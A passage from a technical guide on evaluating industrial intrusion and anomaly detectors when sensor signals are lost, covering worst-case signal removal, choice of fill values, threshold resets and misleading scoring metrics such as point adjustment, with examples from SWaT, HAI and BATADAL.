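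In a small system, a tester can try every combination of missing signals. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports that the AUC of an eight-channel event detector fell from 1.000 to 0.741 with four channels missing and to 0.543 with seven missing. There are only 70 ways to remove four channels from eight, so a tester could run them all and report the worst result as well as the average.

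For larger systems, testers use a greedy search. They remove the signal whose absence hurts detection most, keep it out, and repeat with the remaining signals. Choosing five of 51 signals this way takes 245 runs, or about 41 minutes at ten seconds per run. The loss measured for those five is only a lower bound on W(5), because removing a different five may do more damage.

The gap can be very large. Ye, Woodford and colleagues (2020), in *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack*, studied the removal of sensors from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the hidden state of a system from its measurements. One of their examples has three hidden quantities and four sensors, with h a small positive number:

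- sensor 1 reads x₁ + h·x₂ + h·x₃
- sensor 2 reads x₁ + h·x₃
- sensor 3 reads x₂
- sensor 4 reads x₃

Only x₁ carries over from one moment to the next, so its estimate can degrade the most when sensors are missing. If sensor 1, 2 or 3 is missing, the other three readings still determine every quantity exactly. Without sensor 4, the filter can no longer separate x₁ from x₃, so the greedy search removes sensor 4 first. Whichever sensor it removes next, a slightly disturbed reading of x₁ remains. The worst pair to remove is instead sensors 1 and 2, because no other sensor measures x₁.

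If x₁ keeps 99% of its value from one moment to the next, the estimation error after losing the worst pair approaches about 50 times the error after losing the greedy pair as h approaches zero. This limiting ratio grows without bound as that percentage approaches 100%. Ye and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the worst loss, unless P = NP. Their proof concerns Kalman filters, but there is no obvious reason to expect a better guarantee for a neural network.

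Intrusion detectors can have the same weakness. The earlier detector that scores the larger of two level readings performs just as well when either sensor drops to zero, but catches no attacks when both do. A greedy search may never try removing both. Testing all 1,275 pairs first would find this pair, and takes about three and a half hours at ten seconds a run. The greedy search can then add signals to the most damaging pairs, though it could still miss three sensors that back one another up.

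Removing signals in realistic units often makes it practical to test every combination. SWaT's six controllers can fail in only 63 combinations, so a tester can run them all in under 11 minutes and find the worst one exactly. That result still depends on the attacks in the test data, and with only 36 attacks, one combination may look worst partly by chance. It is therefore better to choose the worst combination using some of the attacks and measure the loss it causes on the rest.

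Counting signals also treats them all as equally hard to block. Ye and colleagues let the effort of removing a sensor vary and limit the attacker's total effort. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) instead looks for the least-effort set of sensors whose removal makes part of the system's state impossible to work out from the remaining measurements. It gives an exact polynomial-time method for systems in which no more than a fixed number of independent modes share an eigenvalue, roughly a rate of growth or decay. Both approaches add up effort sensor by sensor, so they overstate the effort needed to block a controller's 13 signals together. Assigning an effort to each device instead would correct this.

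### Why random removal gives optimistic results

Random removal usually gives the mildest result of the four rules, partly because many signals matter little. Eight of SWaT's 51 channels are backup pumps, and Goh and colleagues mark two more pumps as unused or not yet installed. A random 10% mask removes five channels, on average including one of these ten. It also leaves any particular channel in place about 90% of the time. If losing one channel cut recall by 50 percentage points and the other channels had no effect, recall would fall by only about five points on average across random masks.

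Random masks almost never simulate a controller failure either. Stage 1 has exactly five channels, so only one of the 2,349,060 possible five-channel masks simulates the loss of its controller. Five-channel masks can't simulate the loss of a controller in stages 2 to 5, because each of those stages has at least nine channels.

Homaei and colleagues tested Physics-GAT this way on BATADAL, a benchmark of attacks on a model water network, by masking 10% of the sensors at random. F1 was 0.965, compared with 0.979 on complete data. The 95% confidence interval for the complete-data score runs from 0.971 to 0.986, so the loss is probably real but small. They don't report how much the score varies between masks. They also state that methods without a graph of the network decline sharply, but give no scores for them.

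The result supports the claim that Physics-GAT tolerates scattered sensor loss on this benchmark. This is partly because the software estimates the features of an unmeasured point from its measured neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. When a tenth of the sensors are missing at random, most of them still have a working neighbour. If a district's radio link failed, neighbouring sensors would be lost together, and we can infer little from this result about how the detector would perform. Homaei and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

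A score that doesn't change when signals are removed needs a different check. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents running a simulated power grid. It flags forecasts, voltage estimates and control actions that contradict physics or the measurements, so it detects the agents' mistakes rather than attacks. When an additional 20% of the voltage-meter readings went missing, its AUPRC was 0.847, compared with 0.846 without the extra loss, and its false-alarm rate was 4.91% against a target of 5%.

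Bahi and Masrur note that this result is consistent with tests "that mostly do not use the meters". The grid has 97 medium-voltage connection points but only 16 voltage meters. At each point, GridAnchor compares the estimated voltage with the voltage that the forecast implies, a comparison that needs no meter. Two other comparisons need a meter, so GridAnchor can make them only at the 16 metered points. The result therefore supports the claim that GridAnchor hardly needs these meters, but it does not show how GridAnchor copes with losing inputs it depends on.

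Judging by the device map, removing the substation's measurements would be a harder test than the missing-data test, which removed only readings from the 16 voltage meters. GridAnchor adjusts all the voltages implied by the forecast to match the measured voltage at the substation, and also checks the forecast against the substation's power reading, so losing these measurements could affect features across the whole grid.

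*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) provides evidence that grouping itself matters. It simulated sensor faults in weather station networks in Kenya and Oklahoma, with 15% of stations faulty. The average delay in detecting faults grew as they formed larger clusters of neighbouring stations. A clogged rain gauge surrounded by other clogged gauges, for example, looks like a working gauge on a dry day. The simulated faults produced false readings rather than missing ones, but a detector that fills gaps from neighbours has the same weakness.

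Grouped loss isn't always worse, however. In Gupta's tests, setting a random half of all values to zero raised the convolutional network's error by 201%, while removing any of four groups of related instruments barely changed it. The amounts of data removed differ greatly, so this comparison is weak evidence about grouping. The LSTM results are more informative. Its error rose by 57% when a random half of all values was set to zero, but by 140% when it lost only plasma current, one of 18 signals. Plasma current is also the quantity the model predicts, which makes this an extreme case, and Gupta trained each model only once.

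Random loss is the right model for some faults, such as radio interference or independent wear in sensors from different batches. Operators concerned mainly with such faults would learn little from a worst-case search, and might spend money protecting against a combination that will never occur by accident. Worst-case deletion can also be a poor choice for training. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) found that handwritten-digit classifiers handled deleted inputs better when trained for random deletion than for worst-case deletion. In an outage test, the random removals should match the failure rates in the plant's fault records, so that a sensor that fails every month is removed more often than one that has never failed.

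## Choosing what stands in for a missing value

The value a tester substitutes for a removed input can determine whether the detector raises constant false alarms, misses attacks or behaves as before in the test.

Suppose a tank's level rises and falls steadily between 465 and 535 mm, with a mean of 500 mm and a standard deviation of 20 mm. Engineers usually standardize readings before training a detector, so a level of x mm becomes z = (x − 500)/20. A simple detector measures how far its 51 channels are from their means by summing z² over all of them. In normal operation each channel adds 1 on average, so the sum is about 51, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds 80. An intruder then overfills the tank to 650 mm.

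| What the detector receives as the level | Added to the score in normal operation | Added during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| True reading | 1 on average | 56.25 |
| Raw zero | 625 | 625 |
| Training mean, 500 mm | 0 | 0 |
| Last value received, 510 mm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Zero

In some plants, a cable break would produce a raw zero. Zero is 25 standard deviations below the mean, so it adds 625 to the score, and the alarm stays on until the sensor comes back. Every attack during the outage then coincides with an alarm, so recall is 100%. Someone who measured only recall would conclude that losing the sensor had improved detection, but the false-positive rate is also 100%.

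The alarm can continue after the fault ends. If one feature is the average level over the past hour, ten minutes of zeros lower it by 83 mm, and the last zero stays in the average for an hour.

In other channels a zero may look normal. Many pumps report 0 when off, so a lost pump signal replaced with 0 looks like a stopped pump. Zeros can also look like an attack. *Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection in Industrial Data with SVM and Random Forests* (Duque Anton, Sinha and Schotten, 2019) uses a 41-minute recording from a small two-tank rig. One of the two attacks in the recording sets every sensor and actuator value to 0. A classifier trained on it would probably report an attack whenever a failed link left zeros in the data.

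"Zero fill" can also mean inserting a zero after standardization, when 0 represents the mean, here 500 mm. The linear models in Driverless AI, a commercial modelling package, fill gaps this way, according to its documentation, *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*. If a paper says only that missing values were set to zero, the tank's contribution could be either 625 or 0.

### The training mean

When a sensor fails and its historical mean replaces the reading, that value normally comes from the detector's own software, not from the control system. In the tank example, the mean adds nothing to the score, whatever the water level, so it hides the overfilling unless the attack also disturbs other channels.

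When many channels go missing together, mean filling also makes the detector less sensitive to attacks elsewhere. Losing the 13 channels of SWaT's stage 5 controller would lower the normal score of this simple detector from about 51 to about 38. An attack on another stage would then have to add about 42 to the score, instead of 29, to reach the threshold of 80.

The mean should come from the training data, because the test data include attacks. The mean is a poor substitute for a missing on/off signal. For example, the signal of a pump that runs 30% of the time has a mean of 0.3, a value it never takes.

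### The last value received

When a reading is missing, SCADA software that holds the last one keeps reporting the same value. The simple detector never flags a held reading of 510 mm, because that level is normal at any time. A detector that predicts the level from the flows in and out will flag it, but only once the level should have changed.

Suppose the reading freezes at 465 mm just as the inlet pump starts, and the real level rises by 10 mm a minute. After one minute the detector predicts 475 mm, and the squared standardized error is 0.25. After seven minutes it predicts 535 mm, and the squared error is 12.25. The tank then drains, and seven minutes later the error is back to zero. Any alarm would start while the tank fills and stop while it drains. A test that freezes the signal for one minute would therefore show almost no effect, and on a reservoir that takes a day to fill, even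 an hour might be too short.

Frozen values can also look like attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) uses VeReMi, a benchmark of false messages between vehicles. In one VeReMi attack, a car repeatedly broadcasts the same fixed position. If a legitimate car's position updates stopped arriving and the software repeated the last one, the detector would receive much the same pattern.

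### Interpolation

Linear interpolation fills a gap with a straight line from the last reading before it to the first reading after it, but a live detector doesn't have that later reading yet.

In a recorded test, interpolation fills the gap using a reading that a live detector would not yet have. Say the level is 510 mm when the link fails and 650 mm when it returns ten minutes later, after the intruder has overfilled the tank. Interpolation puts the level at 580 mm halfway through the gap, which adds 16 to the score five minutes before a live detector would receive the 650 mm reading. Interpolation also can't represent a permanent outage, because there is no later reading to draw the line to.

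Duque Anton and colleagues filled in missing values in their other dataset, which contains 274,627 Modbus packets from four days of a simulated gas pipeline. Forty percent of the values were missing, though nothing had failed. Modbus packets carry only the values that a device has requested, so most packets leave some columns empty. Filling these gaps by interpolating over time did not lower the accuracy of the classifiers. One of them, a support vector machine, reached an accuracy of 92.5% and an F1 of 0.852.

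That result is weak evidence about outages. Training and testing had the same kinds of gap, so the classifiers learned from filled data, and a value missing from one packet would normally arrive in a later one. The values are probably missing at random rather than completely at random, because what a packet contains depends on what the controller asked for, and the packet's function code and length partly reveal that. Duque Anton and colleagues considered the gaps completely random because they were spread over all features and attack types. Length was also the second most important feature in their ranking, so the classifiers may have been able to infer which values were real. A live version would have to hold the last requested value.

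### Estimates from other signals

Model-based imputation estimates the missing signal from the others, using a learned model of how the signals are related. The model may be as simple as a regression of tank level on flow. SUCCESS-6G, a project on vehicle networks, filled gaps with a model of how measurements change over time and relate to one another. A control system supplies such an estimate only if someone has installed software to produce it.

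When a missing tank level is estimated from the other signals, the detector receives a value that agrees with its other inputs, so its anomaly score tends to stay low. If an intruder overfills the tank by running the inlet pump, the flow meter records the extra water, the estimated level rises, and the detector may still catch the attack. If the other signals show no trace of the attack, the estimate stays normal and the detector misses it.

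Even the best possible estimate can be the wrong input for a detector trained on complete data. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, showed that the resulting error depends on how curved the model's output is and how uncertain the missing value remains. For a single missing reading, the model's output falls short of the correct average by roughly

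½ · f″ · v

where f″ is the curvature of the output and v is the variance left in the reading once the other signals are known. For the tank's z² the curvature is 2/400. If the other signals reveal nothing about the level, v is 400 and the shortfall is 1, which is exactly what mean filling loses per channel. If they explain 95% of the variance, v is 20 and the shortfall is only 0.05.

One remedy is multiple imputation, which means drawing several plausible values, running the detector on each and averaging the results. Levels of 480 and 520 mm each add 1 to the score, so averaging the results also adds 1, whereas filling in their mean, 500 mm, would add 0. In *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) proved that this procedure lets an optimal complete-data model predict optimally on incomplete data. However, the draws must come from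 the correct distribution, and one learned from normal operation doesn't apply while an intruder is overfilling the tank.

### Native handling and XGBoost's default branch

Some models, such as XGBoost, accept missing values. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. At each split, a row goes left or right depending on whether a feature is below or above a threshold, and rows that lack the feature follow a default branch.

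Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, explain how the program learns the direction of that branch. Each training row has a gradient g, which measures how the loss changes with the row's current prediction, and a second derivative h, which acts as a weight. For each feature, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add up g and h over all rows at the split, including those that lack the feature. Call the totals G and H.
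2. Sort the rows that have the feature from low to high, and move them to the left branch one at a time. Everything else stays on the right, including the rows with gaps. Compute the gain at each threshold.
3. Scan again from high to low, this time with the gaps on the left.
4. Keep the threshold and direction with the highest gain.

The gain is

G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)

where L and R mark the totals for the left and right branches, and λ is a constant that restrains extreme predictions.

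For example, a training set might have ten rows: four normal rows with low levels, four attacks with high levels, and two attacks with the level missing. With squared-error loss and a starting prediction of 0.5, g is +0.5 for a normal row and −0.5 for an attack, and h is 1 for every row. If λ is 1 and the threshold lies between the low and high levels, the gain is 1.99 when the rows with missing levels go right and 0.85 when they go left. XGBoost therefore sends missing levels to the right, where the other attacks are.

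Retraining without the two rows with gaps gives a gain of 1.6 in both scans, because there are no missing rows to place. The branch still gets a default direction, but it comes from the code's tie-breaking rule rather than from the data. If ties always went right, a missing level would act like an infinitely high one at every split, and any outage might look like an overfilled tank. The detector might instead miss every overfilling during an outage if ties always went left. An XGBoost detector trained on complete data will therefore run without raising an error when a sensor fails, but its default branches are a poor indication of what the gap means.

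Other programs have different rules for gaps that never occurred in training. In *What happens with missing values during prediction?*, AlbertoEAF (2020) asked the developers of LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, about such gaps. A maintainer replied that LightGBM converts the missing number to zero and compares that with the threshold. For the tank, "native handling" would then mean filling the gap with a raw zero. A later GitHub proposal criticized LightGBM for doing this without a warning or an error, so that the model would return a prediction even with every feature missing.

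The histogram-based boosted trees in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, send such gaps to whichever branch received more training rows. *Missing Values*, in H2O's documentation, describes the same rule. Most rows in intrusion data are normal, so this rule probably causes more missed attacks than false alarms. Participants in the GitHub discussion *BUG(?) Missing-values in RandomForest only during inference time* raised the same concern about bias towards the larger class in scikit-learn's random forests. The proposed fix was to choose a branch at random, with probability proportional to the number of training rows in each.

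The input format can also change how a model treats a zero. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its trees treat the empty entries of a sparse matrix as missing, while its linear models treat them as zeros. Sparse matrices save space by leaving out zeros, so the trees may treat a pump's actual reading of 0 as missing. Testers can quickly check for this before any removal test by scoring the same row twice, once with a gap and once with an explicit zero, using the installed version of the software and the real input format.

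### Impute or tolerate?

Researchers disagree about whether to fill gaps or build a detector that tolerates them. Razavi-Far, Wan and colleagues (2022) tested both approaches on VeReMi in *To Tolerate or To Impute Missing Values in V2X Communications Data?*, comparing their own methods with nine imputation methods and five missing-tolerant ones. Their own missing-tolerant method performed significantly better than the others.

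An earlier thesis with the same title, *To Tolerate or To Impute Missing Values in V2X Communications Data?* (Wan, 2021), reports more mixed results. Wan made 880 incomplete datasets from 20 complete ones, with 1% to 20% of values missing. The best method overall was a missing-tolerant one that trains many small classifiers on random subsets of the features. For each incoming message, it combines the outputs of only those classifiers whose features have all arrived. It was also the slowest method, taking 25.4 milliseconds in the test phase against 0.025 for the best imputation method, although Wan judged this fast enough to keep up with incoming messages. The other four missing-tolerant methods did worse than every imputation method.

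The eight imputation methods led to similar average detection accuracies, between 96.6% and 97.2%. Lower reconstruction error did not mean higher accuracy. A method based on expectation maximization had the smallest error, 0.140, and an accuracy of 97.01%, while k-means clustering had an error of 0.334 and an accuracy of 97.16%.

A theoretical result may explain the near-tie. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible model trained on unlimited examples can make the best possible predictions with almost any fill, even when data are missing not at random. This works because the model can usually tell from the filled data which values were missing. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) makes this ability to "de-impute" a condition.

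By this standard, zero is an excellent fill for the tank, because no genuine level reading is zero. The mean, 500 mm, is worse because genuine readings can equal it. If the sensor rounds to whole millimetres, about 1.4% of genuine readings are exactly 500. With 1% of readings lost and filled with 500, roughly 41% of the rows that show 500 are fills, and a detector can't identify them from the level alone. So zero, which ruins a detector trained on complete data, may be one of the best fills for a detector trained with gaps. An availability mask would mark the missing readings directly.

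The guarantee holds only with more data than plants have, particularly on attacks. With limited samples, Le Morvan and colleagues got the best results by training the imputation and the prediction together. The guarantee also assumes that values go missing in service in the same way as in training, but an intruder has no reason to follow that pattern.

Sedar and Kalalas object that Razavi-Far and colleagues treated detection as a static problem and ignored the order of messages. They used reinforcement learning to train a detector that reads messages in sequence, then introduced gaps across the whole dataset and compared it with XGBoost's native handling of missing values. With 20% of values missing completely at random, F1 for delayed messages fell less for the sequential detector (from 0.82 to 0.78) than for XGBoost (from 0.55 to 0.41). For cars that broadcast a constant position, it fell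 more for the sequential detector (from 0.98 to 0.58) than for XGBoost (from 0.88 to 0.59).

Another option is to train models that rarely rely on features missing at prediction time, as Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025) do in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*.

Comparing imputation with tolerating missing values is mainly useful for deciding how to train a new detector. Wan's classifiers were trained on data with missing values, and most of the theory assumes the same. The comparison is therefore of little help when a detector trained on complete data has just lost a sensor.

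### Running at least two fills

Published studies often omit how they handled missing values. *To impute or not to impute* (2025) cites a review in which 56 of 152 studies of clinical prediction models gave no information about missing data. The report of a removal test should include the fill value, whether the tester inserted it before or after standardization, and, if the detector handles missing values natively, whether the training data had gaps.

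A test should also use at least two fills, one that the plant's software would deliver and another that errs in a different direction. The mean and the last value are a poor pair because both usually look normal, and the results can agree for that reason alone.

For the tank, it is useful to test both raw zero and the mean as fill values. With zeros, the alarm never stops, and a tester who tried nothing else might conclude that the detector can't work without the level sensor. With the mean, the detector still catches most attacks on other equipment but misses the overfilled tank. The zeros therefore cause the constant alarm, and changing a line of preprocessing code would stop it. When a result depends on the fill value like this, the tester should report it as an effect of the fill before drawing any conclusion about the sensor.

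## Running the test and scoring the result

After choosing which signals to remove and what to replace them with, a tester still has to split the data, set the alarm threshold and count detections. A careless choice in any of these steps can hide a real loss in detection performance or suggest a false one.

### The steps in order

1. Split the data by time. Use the earliest normal operation for training, a later stretch of normal operation for setting the threshold, and the latest data, including the attacks, for testing.
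2. Train the detector on complete data and freeze it, along with the means and scales that prepare its inputs.
3. Set the threshold on the second stretch to give a target false-positive rate, such as 1%.
4. Score the intact test data.
5. Remove the chosen signals from the raw test data for a set period, insert the fill value and recompute the features.
6. Score the altered data at the old threshold, then at a threshold reset for the outage.
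7. Repeat with other start times, outage lengths and sets of signals, and with detectors trained from other random seeds.
8. Plot the scores against the amount removed, with intervals.

Time order matters because two consecutive ten-row windows share nine rows. Shuffling the windows before the split therefore puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. *SoK* (2023), a review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, criticises a gas-pipeline study for shuffling, because the classifier had probably seen samples of every attack during training.

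How the records are split into training and test sets can affect the result more than anything else in the test. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a boosted-tree detector on CICIDS-2017, a five-day recording of ordinary network traffic. The detector caught 99.8% of attacks when the records were split at random, but only 8.1% when it was trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday. Part of the drop occurred because most of Friday's attacks were of kinds that were scarce earlier in the week.

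Even a time-ordered split needs small gaps between its parts, or a window at the start of one part will contain readings from the part before. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) discarded five window starts at each boundary, which matches the five past readings its detector uses.

Without the intact run in step 4, a tester can blame missing signals for false alarms that the detector also raises when every sensor is working. The run is easy to skip when the detector already has a published score. Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on SWaT with thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal time. With every sensor working, four of them flagged 78% to 80% of normal time because their errors on normal data had grown since training.

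An outage's start time matters for any detector that uses past readings. If the outage begins an hour before an attack, the detector has only fill values by the time the attack starts, whereas if it begins midway through, the detector has real readings from the first half of the attack. It makes sense to test both, as well as an outage that begins with the attack. Some outages should also occur during normal operation. If every outage coincides with an attack, the detector can identify attacks from the gaps alone, and the test can't measure false alarms during an outage.

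### Old threshold and reset threshold

Suppose the test set has 10,000 windows, of which 1,200 are attacks and 8,800 are normal.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Attack windows caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1,080 | 88 | 0.91 |
| Signal removed, old threshold | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1,140 | 2,640 | 0.46 |
| Signal removed, threshold reset | 0.60 | 0.01 | 720 | 88 | 0.72 |

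F1 is twice the number of attack windows caught, divided by the sum of that doubled count, the false alarms and the misses. At the old threshold, F1 after the removal is 2,280/(2,280 + 2,640 + 60) = 0.46.

The 0.46 reflects what operators would face if the signal dropped out and nobody changed anything. Recall has gone up only because the detector raises alarms far more often. With a new window every five seconds, the 8,800 normal windows last about 12 hours, and the alarm would be on for 3.7 of those hours. Most operators would probably start to ignore it.

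The 0.72 measures how well this detector could still separate attacks from normal operation if the plant had a suitable threshold ready. False alarms are back to 88, but the detector misses 480 attack windows instead of 120. The 0.72 is the better guide to how much usable evidence the missing signal supplied to this detector, since a reader who saw only the 0.46 might conclude that the detector was useless without the signal. But a reader also needs the 0.46 to expect the large increase in false alarms that came with it.

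A threshold set before an outage can also be too high during it. Filling in missing signals with their means lowers the scores that the simple SWaT detector described earlier gives to normal data, so resetting its threshold for the outage would raise recall.

To reset the threshold, the tester applies the same removal and fill to the normal data from step 3 and takes the same percentile of the new scores. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data is cheating, because it uses attack labels that no plant has during an outage. A plant can prepare its thresholds in advance, but for SWaT's six controllers it would need 63, one for each combination of failures, and a reliable way to tell which controllers have stopped reporting.

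Resetting the threshold from live data is riskier. Shi and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from a 12-hour period that ended an hour earlier. For NSIBF, a detector that combines a neural model with a statistical filter, this cut the false-positive rate on SWaT from 80.3% to 3.3% but also cut recall from 94.1% to 71.1%. For GDN, which predicts each sensor from related ones, recall fell from 93.3% to 16.4%, and the false-positive rate was still 10.4%. SWaT includes an attack that lasts about ten hours, and a threshold based on recent scores can rise to match the scores during the attack.

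The tester should report the false-positive rate that the chosen threshold actually produced. On HAI, a dataset from an industrial control test rig, Shi and colleagues set thresholds to target a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The actual rate was 0.51% with one way of scoring GDN's errors and 2.19% with another.

### Drawing a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots detection performance against the amount of input removed. For SWaT, the horizontal axis could run from zero to six failed controllers. There are 15 ways to lose two controllers and 20 ways to lose three, so each point should show the average and the worst result across all combinations of that size. Two useful lines to plot are recall at the reset threshold and the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

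The end of the curve, where all six controllers are missing and every channel is filled with a constant, is a good check on the test itself. A detector that reads only those channels receives the same input at every moment, so its AUC should be 0.5 once its memory has cleared. A higher AUC means that some information is leaking in, perhaps through a feature that the tester forgot to recompute.

The tester should plot a separate curve for outage length, keeping the set of missing signals fixed, because a long freeze can set off an alarm when a short one does not. Lengths of one minute, ten minutes, one hour and the rest of the recording would cover most cases. The tester should keep scoring after the signals return, until no averaged feature includes fill values.

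The confidence intervals are harder to get right than the curve. If a detector catches 30 of SWaT's 36 attacks after input signals are removed, its per-attack recall is 83%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 68% to 92%. Treating the thousands of windows inside those attacks as independent would make the interval much narrower and misleading.

Shi and colleagues dealt with this by cutting each recording into one-hour blocks and redrawing the blocks at random 200 times. One of their interventions on WADI raised AUC by 0.335, with an interval from 0.073 to 0.558. In a removal test, each redraw should use the same blocks for the intact and the altered data, so that the interval describes the change. The interval still won't cover variation between training runs, so the test also needs several seeds.

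Reporting only the best seed defeats the purpose of running several. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave random detectors with no skill several attempts each and kept the best. With three attempts, they came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of 250 test series when scored by affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an attack. They needed about ten attempts to do this on AUC and related scores, and 41 attempts were not enough on scores based on precision and recall. Lyu recommends preferring scores based on precision and recall, and disclosing the number of attempts. In a removal test, picking the seed that does best on the intact data exaggerates the drop in performance, while picking the one that does best on the altered data understates it.

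### Summary scores that hide a loss

*SoK* points out that a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.88 on SWaT, because only 12% of the data are attacks. Weighted F1 can also be high for such a detector, because it averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for normal data in proportion to the number of rows of each. If 80% of rows are normal, the detector has a weighted F1 of 0.71.

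Bouke and colleagues ran an experiment in which this matters a great deal. They computed entropy features, which measure how varied the packet sizes, timings and control flags of a connection are, and trained boosted trees on clean data. Then they added random noise to each feature at test time only. This was ordinary network traffic, and they disturbed the inputs without removing any, so the numbers say nothing about lost sensors. The design is otherwise that of a test-time removal, and the results on CICIDS-2017 make a small degradation curve:

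| Noise, as a share of each feature's standard deviation | Weighted F1 | Attacks detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 98.6% | 0.996 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 52.1% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 0.826 | 44.3% | 0.743 |
| 25% | 0.786 | 36.0% | 0.663 |

At the lowest noise level, the detector misses nearly half of the attacks, but weighted F1 falls by only 0.11. F1 alone would therefore suggest that the detector degrades gracefully.

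A detection rate alone can also mislead. On a second dataset, CICIDS-2018, the share of attacks detected fell from 38.2% to 23.4% at the lowest noise level, then rose to 31.2% at the highest. But AUC at the highest level was 0.497, no better than guessing, so the extra detections presumably came with just as many extra false alarms.

AUC has a different limitation, because it doesn't measure performance at a particular alarm threshold. In the Friday test, a version of the detector that caught 8.1% of attacks had an AUC of 0.86. It scored most attacks above most normal traffic, but nearly all the attacks were still below the threshold. Bouke and colleagues chose a second threshold from the training data, and the detection rate didn't change. A report on a signal-removal test therefore needs to give recall, the false-positive rate and AUC together.

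### Counting attacks, alarms and delays

*SoK* reports that one long attack accounts for 63% of SWaT's attack samples. A detector that caught only that attack would have a recall of 63% across samples, despite finding just one of the 36 attacks. A detector that caught the other 35 would have a recall of 37%. Removing a sensor that matters only for the long attack could therefore lower recall much more than removing one that matters for ten short attacks, even if the second removal caused the detector to miss more attacks.

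Per-attack recall avoids this by giving each attack equal weight. A table with one row per attack and one column per removal is better, because it shows which attacks the plant would miss. Averages over attacks can hide a wide spread even on complete data. When Shi and colleagues computed GDN's AUC separately for 50 attack intervals in HAI, they got values from 0.25 to 0.999, compared with 0.89 for the pooled data.

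The weakness of per-attack recall is that a single alarm is enough to count an attack as found. Point adjustment, a common scoring rule, makes this much worse. If the detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected when calculating precision and recall over time.

In the earlier example of 10,000 windows, suppose the 1,200 attack windows form 12 attacks of 100 windows each. A detector that flags 3% of windows at random then has a 95% chance of hitting any given attack at least once. After point adjustment, it gets credit for about 1,143 attack windows against 264 false alarms, and its F1 is about 0.88. Without the adjustment, its F1 is about 0.05.

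The same thing happens on real benchmarks. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, found that a random detector scored an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI while flagging 0.17% of the time points. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, concluded that random scores can appear to match a leading method under this rule. In a removal test, a badly degraded detector would keep its F1 under the rule as long as it raised one alarm by chance during each attack.

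Kim and colleagues proposed applying the adjustment only when the detector has flagged at least K% of the attack. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, observe that computing precision before the adjustment would keep it from being inflated, since a detector whose alerts are half wrong should have a precision of 0.5. Both fixes are partial, and leaving the adjustment out would be simpler.

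Outages can also inflate the count of detected attacks. If filling in missing values with zeros causes a constant alarm, that alarm may overlap five attacks and count as five detections. But the operators got only one alarm, which began when the sensor failed, and had no way of noticing the attacks. To prevent this, a tester can credit an alarm only if it starts during an attack, and count each continuous alarm as at most one detection.

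Detection delay, the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, appears in only 48 of the 609 papers that *SoK* reviewed. The average delay is misleading when removing input signals changes which attacks the detector finds. Suppose the detector finds three attacks after 10, 20 and 120 seconds, an average of 50. After the removal, it finds the first two after 15 and 25 seconds and misses the third. Both remaining delays are longer, yet the average has dropped to 20. The share of attacks found within a fixed time, such as five minutes, avoids this problem because missed attacks lower it.

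### The digital-twin degradation study

In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) followed much of the procedure above. Their digital twin is a neural network that predicts a plant's next readings from the last 50. A second model measures how unusual the prediction errors are, and a running sum triggers the alarm when unusual errors persist. They trained and calibrated everything on clean normal data, split in time order. Then they scored the same detector twice without retraining it, once with clean inputs to the twin and once with inputs that arrived ten steps late and could have gaps.

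| Dataset | Inputs | Attacks detected | Mean delay, steps | False-alarm rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Clean | 35 of 35 | 22 | 1.38% | 0.986 |
| SWaT | Degraded | 35 of 35 | 26 | 1.65% | 0.984 |
| HAI | Clean | 48 of 50 | 28 | 0.48% | 0.955 |
| HAI | Degraded | 49 of 50 | 44 | 1.67% | 0.964 |
| BATADAL | Clean | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.50% | 0.396 |
| BATADAL | Degraded | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1.67% | 0.796 |

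Reliability is recall × (1 − false-alarm rate). By that formula the last figure should be about 0.787, a small slip.

Kampourakis and colleagues conclude that degraded inputs don't prevent detection and can make attacks easier to see. The false-alarm rates give reason to doubt this. They measure how often the detector enters an alarm state. Each alarm lasts at least ten steps, and no new alarm can start for 50 steps after it ends. If the rate is per time step, it cannot exceed one in 60, or 1.67%. Two of the three degraded runs have exactly that rate and the third is just below it, so the detector may have been raising a new alarm almost as soon as the rules allowed.

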